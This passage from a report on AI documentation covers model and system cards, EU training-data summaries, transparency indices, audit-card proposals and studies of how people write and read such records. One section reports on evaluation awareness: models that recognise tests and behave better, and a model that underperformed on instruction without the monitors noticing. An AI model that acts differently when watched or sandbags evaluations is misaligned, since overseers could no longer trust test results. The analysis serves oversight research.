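Suppose somebody compresses Kestrel and uploads the result under a new name, with a card that gives only the file size and licence. The copy has had no more testing on viral proteins than the original, but the warning is gone. Compression also changes the file's hash, so the hash can't be used to link the copy to Kestrel.

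### Popular models and private files

Studies of popular models give a much better impression than studies of the whole site.

| Item | More popular models | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Any card | 99.6% of the top 500 (Chae and colleagues) | 67% of 1.86 million (Laufer and colleagues) |
| Licence | 85.0% of the top 500 (Chae and colleagues) | 73.1% of models with over 100 downloads (Erfan and colleagues); 46.8% of compact and derived models (Lu and colleagues) |
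| Training dataset | 39.4% of models with over 100 downloads (Erfan and colleagues) | 7.1% of 1.92 million (Jewitt and colleagues) |
| Limitations section, 2022 | 39.0% of the top 100 cards (Liang and colleagues) | 17.4% of all cards (Liang and colleagues) |

The studies differ in date and method, so the exact gaps mean little, but the direction is the same in every row. Once a model is popular, extra downloads seem to make no difference. Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between downloads and safety keywords within their top 500. The keywords did vary by developer, with more in cards from Meta and Google than in cards for Qwen models. Bajcsy and Keyrouz found a weak correlation between downloads and similarity to NIST's outline across ordinary models, but none among the most popular.

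The right comparison group depends on the reviewer's question. The top 500 are a reasonable guide to what most users see. A specialised biological model may have only a few dozen users and still be a serious dual-use concern, so the wider group is the better comparison for Kestrel.

A company whose public card contains little information may still have detailed records of safety tests that it shows only to regulators or customers, and a count of public cards can't measure these. But the law often doesn't require such records, so a reviewer should ask for them and not assume that they exist.

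### Whether a fuller card would help

In August 2026, Chae and colleagues argued that even a complete card would not be enough to govern open-weight models, because a card can inform people but can't prohibit anything or settle who is responsible once others have copied and changed the weights. They want cards to be accompanied by an acceptable use policy in a standard format and a licence written for models that makes the policy binding. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 cover 61.4% of the top 500 models and grant such broad rights that a separate policy can hardly restrict them. American courts have also generally been sceptical of terms that users could reach only through a link and might never have noticed.

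The card would become a "safety card". Developers would name the parent model and describe how the new model behaved when people tried to misuse it, with the size and date of the test. They would also disclose any other model that had generated training data or graded answers, an influence Chae and colleagues call "hidden heritage". A model trained on another model's answers can acquire the other's refusal behavior even though the two share no weights, and an ordinary parent field would not show the connection.

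Critics could object that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often burden companies without informing anyone. Chae and colleagues fairly reply that people who build on open models are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. The objection that developers would still be describing their own work is harder to answer. A longer form gives a careless or dishonest developer more boxes to tick, and the completed form looks more thorough than a short card.

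Chae and colleagues accept that self-reporting is a limitation, but argue that selective disclosure would be harder to keep up across three documents that have to agree, and that outside audits and checks by the hosting platform could help. The first argument is weak because the same developer writes or chooses all three documents and can make the same false claim in each. The second is much better, but it relies on evidence from someone other than the developer.

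Chae and colleagues themselves doubt that copyright covers model weights, which could make the licence hard to enforce against somebody who never agreed to its terms. A university or company with lawyers might well respect a ban on designing pathogens, but anyone who wanted to design one would ignore it.

Their proposals for the platforms seem more promising than a longer form. They suggest signing cards cryptographically and having software carry information about a model's ancestry through each new release. Hugging Face could, for example, check that a named parent exists and copy its warnings and restrictions into the child's card. The card for a compressed copy of Kestrel would then include the note about viral proteins, if the uploader had named Kestrel as the parent.

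## What leading AI developers disclose

Anyone who doubts a model card on Hugging Face can usually download the model and test it. The companies with the most capable models mostly keep the weights private, so outsiders depend far more on what those companies publish. Mitchell and colleagues wanted a model card to take one or two pages, but the documents for a leading model can now run to more than 200.

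### Three models from September 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each introduced a leading model in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use, and its additional safeguards block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first limited it to trusted cybersecurity partners, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. Argon has a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, summarises the model card briefly and reviews the report in more detail.

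The developers disclose very little about training data. OpenAI mainly says that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Readers can't tell from this whether the data included papers on virology. Google's model card lists what thezvi calls the usual variety of data sources. In the contents list of the card for Claude Opus 5, another 2026 model from Anthropic, the sections on training data, crowd workers and usage policy all begin on page 10, so together they take up about a page. The card for Kestrel, the invented protein model, disclosed more in one line by naming a version of a dataset.

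Developers give dangerous capabilities much more space. On the day it released Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own rules. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In its summary for Argon, Google said it could not rule out that the model had reached several of the company's danger thresholds. Google DeepMind puts full results in its safety reports and only summarises them in model cards, so a reviewer who read only Argon's 14-page card would miss most of the evidence. Even the long reports contain a good deal of guesswork. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios highly uncertain because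 there is so little historical data.

All three companies use outside testers to some extent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 credits CAIS, a non-profit research group, with contributing to a virology test. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a firm that develops automated attacks on AI systems, to test Astra against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Google used a Gray Swan benchmark for the same purpose. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that 0.7% of the attacks succeeded against Argon and none against Carbon, its successor. Using one firm makes results easier to compare, but both companies could fail to test for attacks that Gray Swan has not thought of.

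OpenAI is fairly specific about security. It says it encrypts Astra's checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), restricts access to them, and monitors all work in which the model uses tools, alerting staff who can stop a job. The company had already tightened its controls after an earlier incident, and it paused internal jobs that did not meet the new rules. This is OpenAI's own account, and only access logs could confirm it. The safeguards that Anthropic describes for Fable, and that Help Net Security lists for Carbon, mainly limit what users can do and would offer little protection against someone who stole the weights.

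A reviewer should check whether a test included the model's safeguards. Carbon scored 88.2% on a benchmark for finding flaws in real software and 54.8% on one for judging whether an attacker could exploit them. Both tests were run without safeguards, so the scores are a better guide to what someone who stole the model could do with it than to what a customer could do.

Developers also correct their cards after publication. OpenAI revised Astra's results on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original test. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation from another model that it had attributed to Mythos Preview. Both companies listed these changes with dates. A dated list of corrections lets an investigator work out what a company was telling people at a particular time, and most cards on Hugging Face would benefit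 from one.

### Europe's training-data summaries

The public summary that the EU requires should make up for the thin sections on training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found no summaries from leading developers as of March 2026, when the Commission could not yet enforce the requirement. They reviewed five summaries from Microsoft and other projects, and only the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed.

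Enforcement began on 2 August. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported many new summaries, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. By early December the total had reached 80, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. The Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had graded 64 of them for transparency and for usefulness to people such as copyright holders. These are some of the grades:

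| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark, Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | D | F |

The prospect of fines seems to have produced documents, but not very informative ones. The EU's template asks for domain names, but Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes websites from the educational, government, legal and research sectors without naming any domains. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which edition they had used, so nobody could look up its contents.

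The blogger Maynard compared the types of data source each company declared. Meta, OpenAI and xAI answered yes to all six: public datasets, licensed data, other private data, their own crawling, user data and synthetic data. These answers are probably accurate, but a reader can learn almost nothing from them about the mixture of sources.

The Lab also listed 46 models that it thought needed a summary but lacked one, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. The Lab calls this analysis preliminary, and some entries depend on how many models one summary can cover. The list includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, although Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family names it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also covers all later releases in the model's lifecycle. A family summary saves work, but it can obscure data that a developer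 added to only one model, which may be the data that matters most for dual-use review.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they built their main model, the model itself and its use after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. No later edition seems to have appeared, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the 2025 scores as current in October 2026.

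The drop in the average score overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was the first edition to change the indicators, and it made several of them harder to satisfy. It also scored four companies for the first time, all of them below average, with DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. The other nine companies averaged about 49, or (13 × 40.69 − 86) / 9, so excluding the four new ones removes roughly half of the drop.

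The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, so the researchers had to collect the information on six companies themselves. Much of the improvement in 2024 had come from facts that companies first disclosed in their reports. A company's score on the Index therefore depends partly on whether it submitted a report.

Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its model, but gave no such figure in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Stricter scoring probably doesn't explain these drops, because Amazon's score fell by only two points.

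IBM scored 95, so disclosing nearly everything on the list is possible. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to aim for a very good one. Amazon, Google and OpenAI got no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorised answers.

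Google gave a long answer when the researchers asked for its five largest sources of usage data, but it scored zero. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records that the answer began with a general description of a large-scale pre-training dataset. Google's summary for the EU has almost the same opening. A high score does not guarantee compliance either. IBM scored high, but four of its models are on the AI Accountability Lab's list of missing summaries.

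### Safety results for Chinese models

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported a much lower rate of disclosure in China. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released from 2021 to mid-September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine, or 1.1%, had results by the day of launch, according to The Indian Express. SemiAnalysis counted results from specific tests of a named model, such as tests for harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general claims that a company had trained a model to be safe.

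The count does not show how many models the companies tested, because they may have kept results private. It also includes about 95 releases per company, many of which must be minor versions that few developers anywhere would test separately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so the 3.6% cannot support a comparison between the two countries. These objections apply less to its finding that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, which take up much of an American system card.

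Foreign law may be having some effect on what Chinese companies disclose. In August the AI Accountability Lab found a training-data summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

### Audit Cards and the context of a test

If a card reports that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests, readers cannot interpret the figure until they know who made the requests, how hard those people tried, and whether the tested version had the public version's safeguards. *Audit Cards* recommends that every report include six kinds of context like this, along with the evaluation's assumptions and limits, either in a separate document or within the system card.

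In the paper, four researchers scored 20 reports on leading models that developers and outside testers published between October 2023 and February 2025. A report got 2 points for covering an item comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out.

| Kind of context | What a reader needs to know | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The testers' expertise and background | 0.75 |
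| What | The system tested, the purpose, and when the result will be out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and what the scores mean | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | The testers' access to the model, with or without safeguards, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose the testers, who paid them, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Review | Whether anyone independent checked the work, and how to report errors | 1.10 |

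The reports were weakest on information that would help readers decide whether to trust the testers. Only three of the 20 included any information on how the organisation chose its testers or on conflicts of interest, and those disclosures mostly concerned people hired to provide a human baseline. Seven specified the testers' access or resources. None specified when its results would expire, although a developer may update a model many times after the test.

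Governance rules do not call for much more than developers disclose. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies the researchers examined, eight called for information on integrity and two for information on access and resources.

The scores measure reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a poor test with an honest description could get full marks. The survey also predates the 2026 cards, which are longer and in places better. For example, OpenAI discloses that it ran its jailbreak tests on the model without production safeguards, and that half of the attacks came from an attacker model it had not used to generate training data. These details cover "what" and part of "how" rather well, but on integrity, the account discloses only that OpenAI was testing its own product.

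An audit card takes time to write, which may burden a small testing organisation, and its contents are hard to verify. The researchers accept both points. Their proposal would at least make some omissions visible, since an empty "who paid" field is harder to overlook than a missing paragraph in a 200-page card.

### Tests that the developer chooses

Developers choose which tests to run, which results to publish and which older model to compare them with. thezvi complains that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. Each comparison may be accurate, but readers need the same baseline throughout to tell whether Google's models are getting safer.

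Developers sometimes have good reasons to change their tests. OpenAI dropped two older tests for prompt injection because recent models scored so high that the results no longer distinguished between them. It also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. These changes still leave outsiders with few measurements that cover several generations of models.

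Outsiders could fill the gap with their own tests if they had proper access. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations tried to test Claude Fable 5 and could not finish. The model refused some of their prompts, and Anthropic's system sent others to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark this happened with every prompt. Some testers also withheld their private questions because of Anthropic's data retention policy. Safeguards on a dangerous model thus make it harder to check the developer's claims about it. Special access would stop testers' prompts from being refused or rerouted, and a confidential test in a hardware enclave might let them use their private questions.

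### Models without a card of their own

A company usually publishes a model card when it releases a model, but its own staff may have been using the model for some time. OpenAI decided that Astra needed safeguards even for internal use, because it was skilled at hacking and could act on its own. The company now runs alignment tests that can block internal use, followed by a period of restricted access. The public learned of these arrangements from Astra's card, at release. If OpenAI had kept Astra for its own research, it might never have published a card, and the American state laws that require a transparency report on release would not have required one.

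An internal model can be stolen or help with dangerous research even if it never reaches a customer. Companies can document such models publicly, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it published a model card for Claude Mythos Preview while keeping the model from general release. Publishing the card was Anthropic's choice, and outsiders can't check whether other cards are missing because they have no list of internal models.

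Released models can also go without full documentation. In 2025, OpenAI did not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google said it would issue a fuller report once per model family, according to Fortune. A critic objected that a version fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the base model. Google still relies in places on documentation for related models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash for acceptable use and further limitations. Referring to an earlier card is fine for a usage policy that has not changed, but it is a poor substitute for new tests if the newer model can do more.

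### Models that recognise a test

A test of behaviour is meant to predict what a model will do in ordinary use. The prediction may fail if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. In that case the measured rate of misbehaviour is

m = s × a + (1 − s) × u

Here s is the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, a is its misbehaviour rate when it does, and u is its rate when it does not. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of test cases and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. The rate on the card would be 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5%. If the model rarely suspected a test in real work, its rate there would be close to ten times as high.

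Outsiders can't work out s, a and u from a typical card, but s seems to be high for some models. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a leading model it examined before release nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment test. thezvi notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did. Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently, and thezvi found evidence in both directions for Argon. A model could also suspect a test during real work, which would narrow the gap between the two rates.

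OpenAI measures a related behaviour by searching the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, for passages about grading or monitoring. The method misses anything the model does not write down, and Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without the monitors noticing. A low count of such passages is therefore weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

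More realistic tests should help. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with Sol. Such tasks are presumably harder to tell from real work than an invented dilemma about sabotage. The comparison would still mislead if Astra was better than Sol at recognising the simulation, so a reviewer would want to see how often each model recognised it alongside the result.

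### What developers hold back, and who could see it

Blankvoort and colleagues think that developers became more secretive about training data to gain a competitive advantage and avoid liability. The competitive motive is real, since a rival could save a lot of money by copying a good data mixture. For a reviewer, liability is a worse excuse, because the facts that might lose a company a lawsuit are often the ones somebody should examine.

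Security is the best reason for leaving information out of a public card. Publishing the prompts that defeated Astra's safeguards, or the locations where OpenAI stores its checkpoints, would help people trying to misuse or steal the models. But security does not justify every omission, such as who paid a testing firm or how many days the testers had, because those details would not help an attacker.

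A fuller private version for reviewers would address most of these concerns. It could contain the training datasets, the successful attacks, the access records for the weights, and every test the company ran, including those left out of the public card. Regulators in Europe can already demand some of this for general-purpose models. Google has said it takes part in the American government's voluntary process for giving officials access to models before release, so officials may learn things about Argon that are not in its 231 pages of documents.

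Interviews for *Audit Cards* suggest that the two versions would suit different readers. Policymakers have little time and tend to read evaluation reports at a high level, while auditors use the technical detail. Two of the ten interviewees also said that outside testers have access to companies' models only because the companies allow it. This dependence would weaken private versions, because a tester who expects to need access again may go easy on the company.

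Private disclosure also requires the public to trust the reviewers. The company could reduce the need for trust by publishing a hash of the full version, which would not reveal any secrets, and a list of the subjects it had removed. If a model later caused harm, an investigator could use the hash to check that the file the company handed over was the one the reviewers had read. California already requires large developers to describe what they redact.

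## Studies of the people who write and read the records

A fuller private file would help a reviewer only if somebody had time to write it and the reviewer could understand it. Researchers have proposed many documentation formats but have rarely studied how people use them. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed formats and 22 empirical studies, though its table lists only 21 studies. For 26 of the 37 formats, including datasheets and model cards, the only evaluation in the table is a demonstration with a filled-in example. Another four had no evaluation.

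Winecoff and Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy group, identified four ways documentation is supposed to improve the management of AI. They concede that little evidence links documentation directly to better outcomes.

Documentation is meant partly to inform people who use a dataset or model that others built. Readers without technical training seem to get much less from it than its designers hope. In one laboratory study, many non-technical practitioners who used documentation to assess a model's risks could not identify what the model was for. One participant expected to lose patience after 30 or 40 seconds of searching.

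Documentation is also meant to help teams work together, but people tend to skim a document and then arrange a meeting. User interface designers often prefer to ask the data scientists directly. This works inside a company but is much harder when another organisation built the model. The contact name on the card for Kestrel, the invented protein model, may therefore be one of its more useful lines.

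Writing a card is also supposed to make developers reflect on possible harm. A study of Wikipedia communities found that people made better-informed design decisions when they discussed trade-offs together as part of the documentation. But reflection is limited by what the writer knows. Some practitioners misunderstood how bias could arise in their work and wrote that it was not a concern.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that documentation improves development in general, for example by preserving knowledge when staff leave or keeping colleagues from repeating a failed experiment. Most of it consists of practitioners' expectations, expressed in interviews, and arguments by the people who designed the formats.

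### Interviews and surveys

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews in which 45 practitioners from 28 organisations named documentation among the biggest challenges in putting machine-learning systems into use. They complained about incomplete and outdated documents, and found that documentation for public datasets was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data".

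*One Documentation Does Not Fit All* (2025) reports that Chang and Custis surveyed 24 practitioners about fitting documentation into their work. Chang and Custis suggested making documentation a compulsory deliverable of every AI project, according to *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025). A survey of this size can show what kinds of problems exist, but not how common they are. Even in a random sample of 24, a problem that half the respondents mentioned could affect between about 30% and 70% of the profession.

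Neither study compared people who documented their work with people who did not, and both relied on self-reports. Someone who blames a poor card on lack of time may be right, but may also prefer that explanation to admitting the work seemed pointless.

### Why cards are late, thin or copied

The studies that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed largely agree that organisations seldom give documentation priority unless a regulation or a client requires it, and that it counts for less in promotions than product work. The people who write a card are often not the ones who benefit from it. For example, R. Osei, who leads the Kestrel group, would get little credit for a card that saved a security officer an afternoon.

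Gebru and colleagues warned from the start that datasheets would always take time and that organisations would have to change their workflows to allow for it. In early trials of a similar format, writing took two or three hours, not counting time spent gathering the information. At two and a half hours per project, a facility with 500 projects a year would spend 1,250 hours writing, or about 33 working weeks.

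Under pressure, people leave questions blank or reuse text from another system. Rao and colleagues found that 96% of the Hugging Face cards that mentioned risks had text identical to an earlier card's. Some of this copying is harmless, since a compressed model shares many of its parent's risks, but a reader cannot tell if the person who copied the text considered whether it still applied.

Writers may also not know who their readers are. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) still lists unclear purpose among the main problems with cards and datasheets. When researchers developed a format for health data, machine-learning experts cared most about what the dataset contained, while medical experts wanted details of diagnoses and data collection. With Kestrel, a biologist would ask which viral sequences remained in the data, and a security officer would ask where the weights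 were. Separate documents would suit each reader better, but would take longer to write and could easily contradict each other.

Documentation often fits badly into practitioners' other work. Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners made more errors and noted fewer ethical considerations when they had to use a separate documentation tool instead of one built into their usual software. To address this problem, *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* proposes nudging data scientists to think about the model card while they develop the model.

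*Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) describes dataset documentation as mainly retrospective, because people write it when the data already exist. By then they have forgotten details, and reconstructing them is slow and prone to error. If an investigator asked the Kestrel group in October 2026 why it had left unlabelled sequences unscreened the previous November, its members could sincerely give a wrong answer.

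Even a writer with time and a good memory may leave things out. Some practitioners feel unqualified to speculate about how others will use a model, and some worry that a list of known dangers will give readers a false sense of security. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that a datasheet could expose an organisation to legal risk, for example by revealing proprietary information, and that nobody can anticipate every misuse. The writer may also have no power to act on a danger after recording it. An ethnographic study in Winecoff and Bogen's review found that business demands largely determined how an organisation documented its data, whatever its staff believed.

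### Experiments with readers

Experiments avoid some of the problems of self-report because researchers can watch what people do. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked engineers to think aloud while they worked with unfamiliar training data for facial recognition. Engineers who had a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those who did not, and relied on it heavily to work out what an issue involved.

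Winecoff and Bogen note, however, that engineers without a datasheet often recognised similar concerns once the researcher prompted them, and that both groups struggled to produce a concrete plan. A reviewer who asks a good question might therefore achieve much of what a datasheet does.

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a document's form by giving 235 people in the United States a short card about one AI system and a longer report about another, in random order. The card and the report had much the same content. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognised faces and a supermarket camera that read number plates, both hypothetical. After reading each document, developers and compliance experts wrote an email advising an ethics committee for or against the system, and members of the public wrote to the organisation that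 had installed it. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Readers | Score with card | Score with report | Average time with card | Average time with report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 developers | 3.53 | 2.17 | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 40 s |
| 65 compliance experts | 3.59 | 2.31 | 7 min 24 s | 9 min 55 s |
| 105 members of the public | 2.92 | 1.91 | 5 min 26 s | 6 min 34 s |

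The improvement in scores is large and is good evidence that layout and length matter. But the scoring rewarded emails that covered risks, benefits, data and mitigations, which are also the card's main headings, so a writer could do well by following the card section by section. Compliance experts made an average of 3.26 arguments with the card and 2.95 with the report, a much smaller gain than the one in their scores. Some of them also preferred the report because it allowed a more thorough analysis. Bogucka and colleagues do not think cards can replace detailed reports where someone has to support a claim of compliance.

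The experiment measured how well people defended a decision but did not test whether the card changed it. Few experiments have tested this, and the closest is the final study by Rao and colleagues. In it, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for captioning photographs or for transcribing speech. They first chose from short descriptions, then read risk information about both models and an account of a real incident involving a similar use, and could change their choice. Each person did this once with the risk sections of the original model cards and once with reports from RiskRAG, a tool that assembles risks from other cards and from records of past incidents.

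Developers changed their choice 82% of the time with RiskRAG and 76% with the original cards, a difference of two people in a group of 38. Designers changed theirs 70% and 62% of the time, a difference of three people, and media professionals did not change their minds more often with RiskRAG. These differences are too small to show that RiskRAG changed decisions more often than the original cards did, but developers and designers explained their choices better with RiskRAG.

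The high rate of change in both conditions is more striking but hard to interpret. Everyone read about an incident as well as the risk information, and no group chose a second time without reading anything new. The incident alone may have changed many minds. Rao and colleagues also picked pairs of models with comparable strengths and risks so that neither was the right answer, which means the study cannot show whether people chose better.

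*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) reports an experiment with 365 participants in which people who saw how much energy AI models used were more likely to pick the small model. The effect was stronger among people with stronger pro-environmental attitudes. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to put a prominent warning on a card, but comparing two energy figures is much easier than judging whether a protein model could help somebody design a virus.

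None of these experiments recruited security reviewers, dual-use reviewers, or people who read audit logs or sign teardown records. The compliance experts come closest, but they were online volunteers assessing a supermarket's cameras, and the researchers relied largely on what the volunteers said about their jobs. A more relevant experiment would give biosecurity reviewers a set of project files, some with a serious flaw, and count how many flaws they caught with and without a card. It would also have to count the harmless projects they blocked, since a frightening card could raise the number of flaws caught by making reviewers reject everything.

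### Cards written by language models

A language model could write cards for developers who lack the time. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) present one tool that rearranges an existing card to fit a standard template and another that writes a card from a model's files and any associated paper. They tested both on 48 models from Hugging Face.

The researchers checked the rearranged cards by breaking each original into a list of separate facts, typically 69, and looking for each fact in the new version. A language model drafted the lists, and two of the researchers corrected them. The median card was missing 4.5% of the facts, or about three of the 69. Only 1.9% of sections contained misplaced material.

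Writing a card from scratch was harder. Toma and colleagues compared the new cards with the originals and found an average similarity in meaning of about 0.9, where 1 is identical. They separately checked the cards for accuracy and found 26 of the 48 (54%) entirely correct. The others typically had one inaccurate section. Some errors came from citing a source that did not support the statement, and others from speculation. The cards matched the originals less well in sections that required judgement, such as caveats and recommendations.

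The 48 models were also unusually easy cases, because Toma and colleagues started with the 1,000 most popular models and kept only those with long, detailed cards. The associated paper made the biggest difference to the results, so the tool would probably do worse on a model without one.

Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026), in *AdaQE-CG*, went further by filling gaps in a model's card with material from other models' cards. Their software first searches the model's paper and web page, rewriting its question up to ten times if the answer is incomplete. If a field is still empty, it finds cards for similar models and adapts their content. It is allowed to do this for intended uses, limitations and ethical considerations, but not for facts such as the developer's name. Two language models and two groups of three master's students then scored the results from 1 to 5 for qualities such as accuracy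 and usefulness.

| Judge | Model cards: human version | Model cards: generated | Dataset cards: human version | Dataset cards: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 4.29 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 4.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.33 | 4.46 | 4.31 | 4.48 |
| Student group 1 | 3.98 | 3.74 | 3.59 | 3.34 |
| Student group 2 | 3.50 | 3.32 | 3.70 | 2.74 |

Both language models preferred the generated cards, while both groups of students preferred the human ones. A developer who used only automated judges would conclude that the software wrote better cards than people did. Graduate students wrote the human versions after reading the original card, the paper and a machine-made draft, so the experiment does not compare the software with somebody who trained the model.

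RiskRAG takes a similar approach but covers only risks. Rao and colleagues tested whether it could recover the risks listed on 215 popular model cards using only information from similar models. With the settings they chose, it found 75% of them, but only 20% of what it retrieved matched anything on the original card. Some of the rest was relevant material that the developers had omitted. Rao and colleagues present the tool as an aid to developers, who would still have to decide which risks applied.

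Borrowed text is risky on the points a dual-use reviewer cares about. Suppose Zhang and colleagues' software filled in a blank limitations field for Kestrel, and the most similar card belonged to a protein model whose developers had removed every viral sequence. The software might adapt that claim for Kestrel, although Kestrel's own group had removed only the labelled viral sequences. The card would look more complete but be more misleading than if the field were blank. Newer language models will probably make fewer mistakes with the sources they are given, but they still can't recover reasons that nobody recorded.

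Automation may also reduce the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to prompt. A developer who writes that nobody has tested Kestrel on viral proteins has to notice the gap first, and might then decide to run a test. Someone who approves a generated draft may never notice the gap. Neither Toma and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured this loss.

The loss would be smaller if the developer was not going to reflect anyway. Many models on Hugging Face have no card, or have only an unfilled template or copied text. For ordinary models like these, a clearly labeled generated card that links to its sources is probably an improvement. Winecoff and Bogen also point out that busy people may automate the work on their own if they have no sanctioned way to do it.

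For a project that needs dual-use review, dividing the work between software and researchers makes more sense. Software can copy Kestrel's 8,064 GPU hours from the scheduler and hash the weights more reliably than a tired researcher can. R. Osei should write the reason for not screening the unlabelled sequences, and should do so in November 2025, while the group could still screen them.
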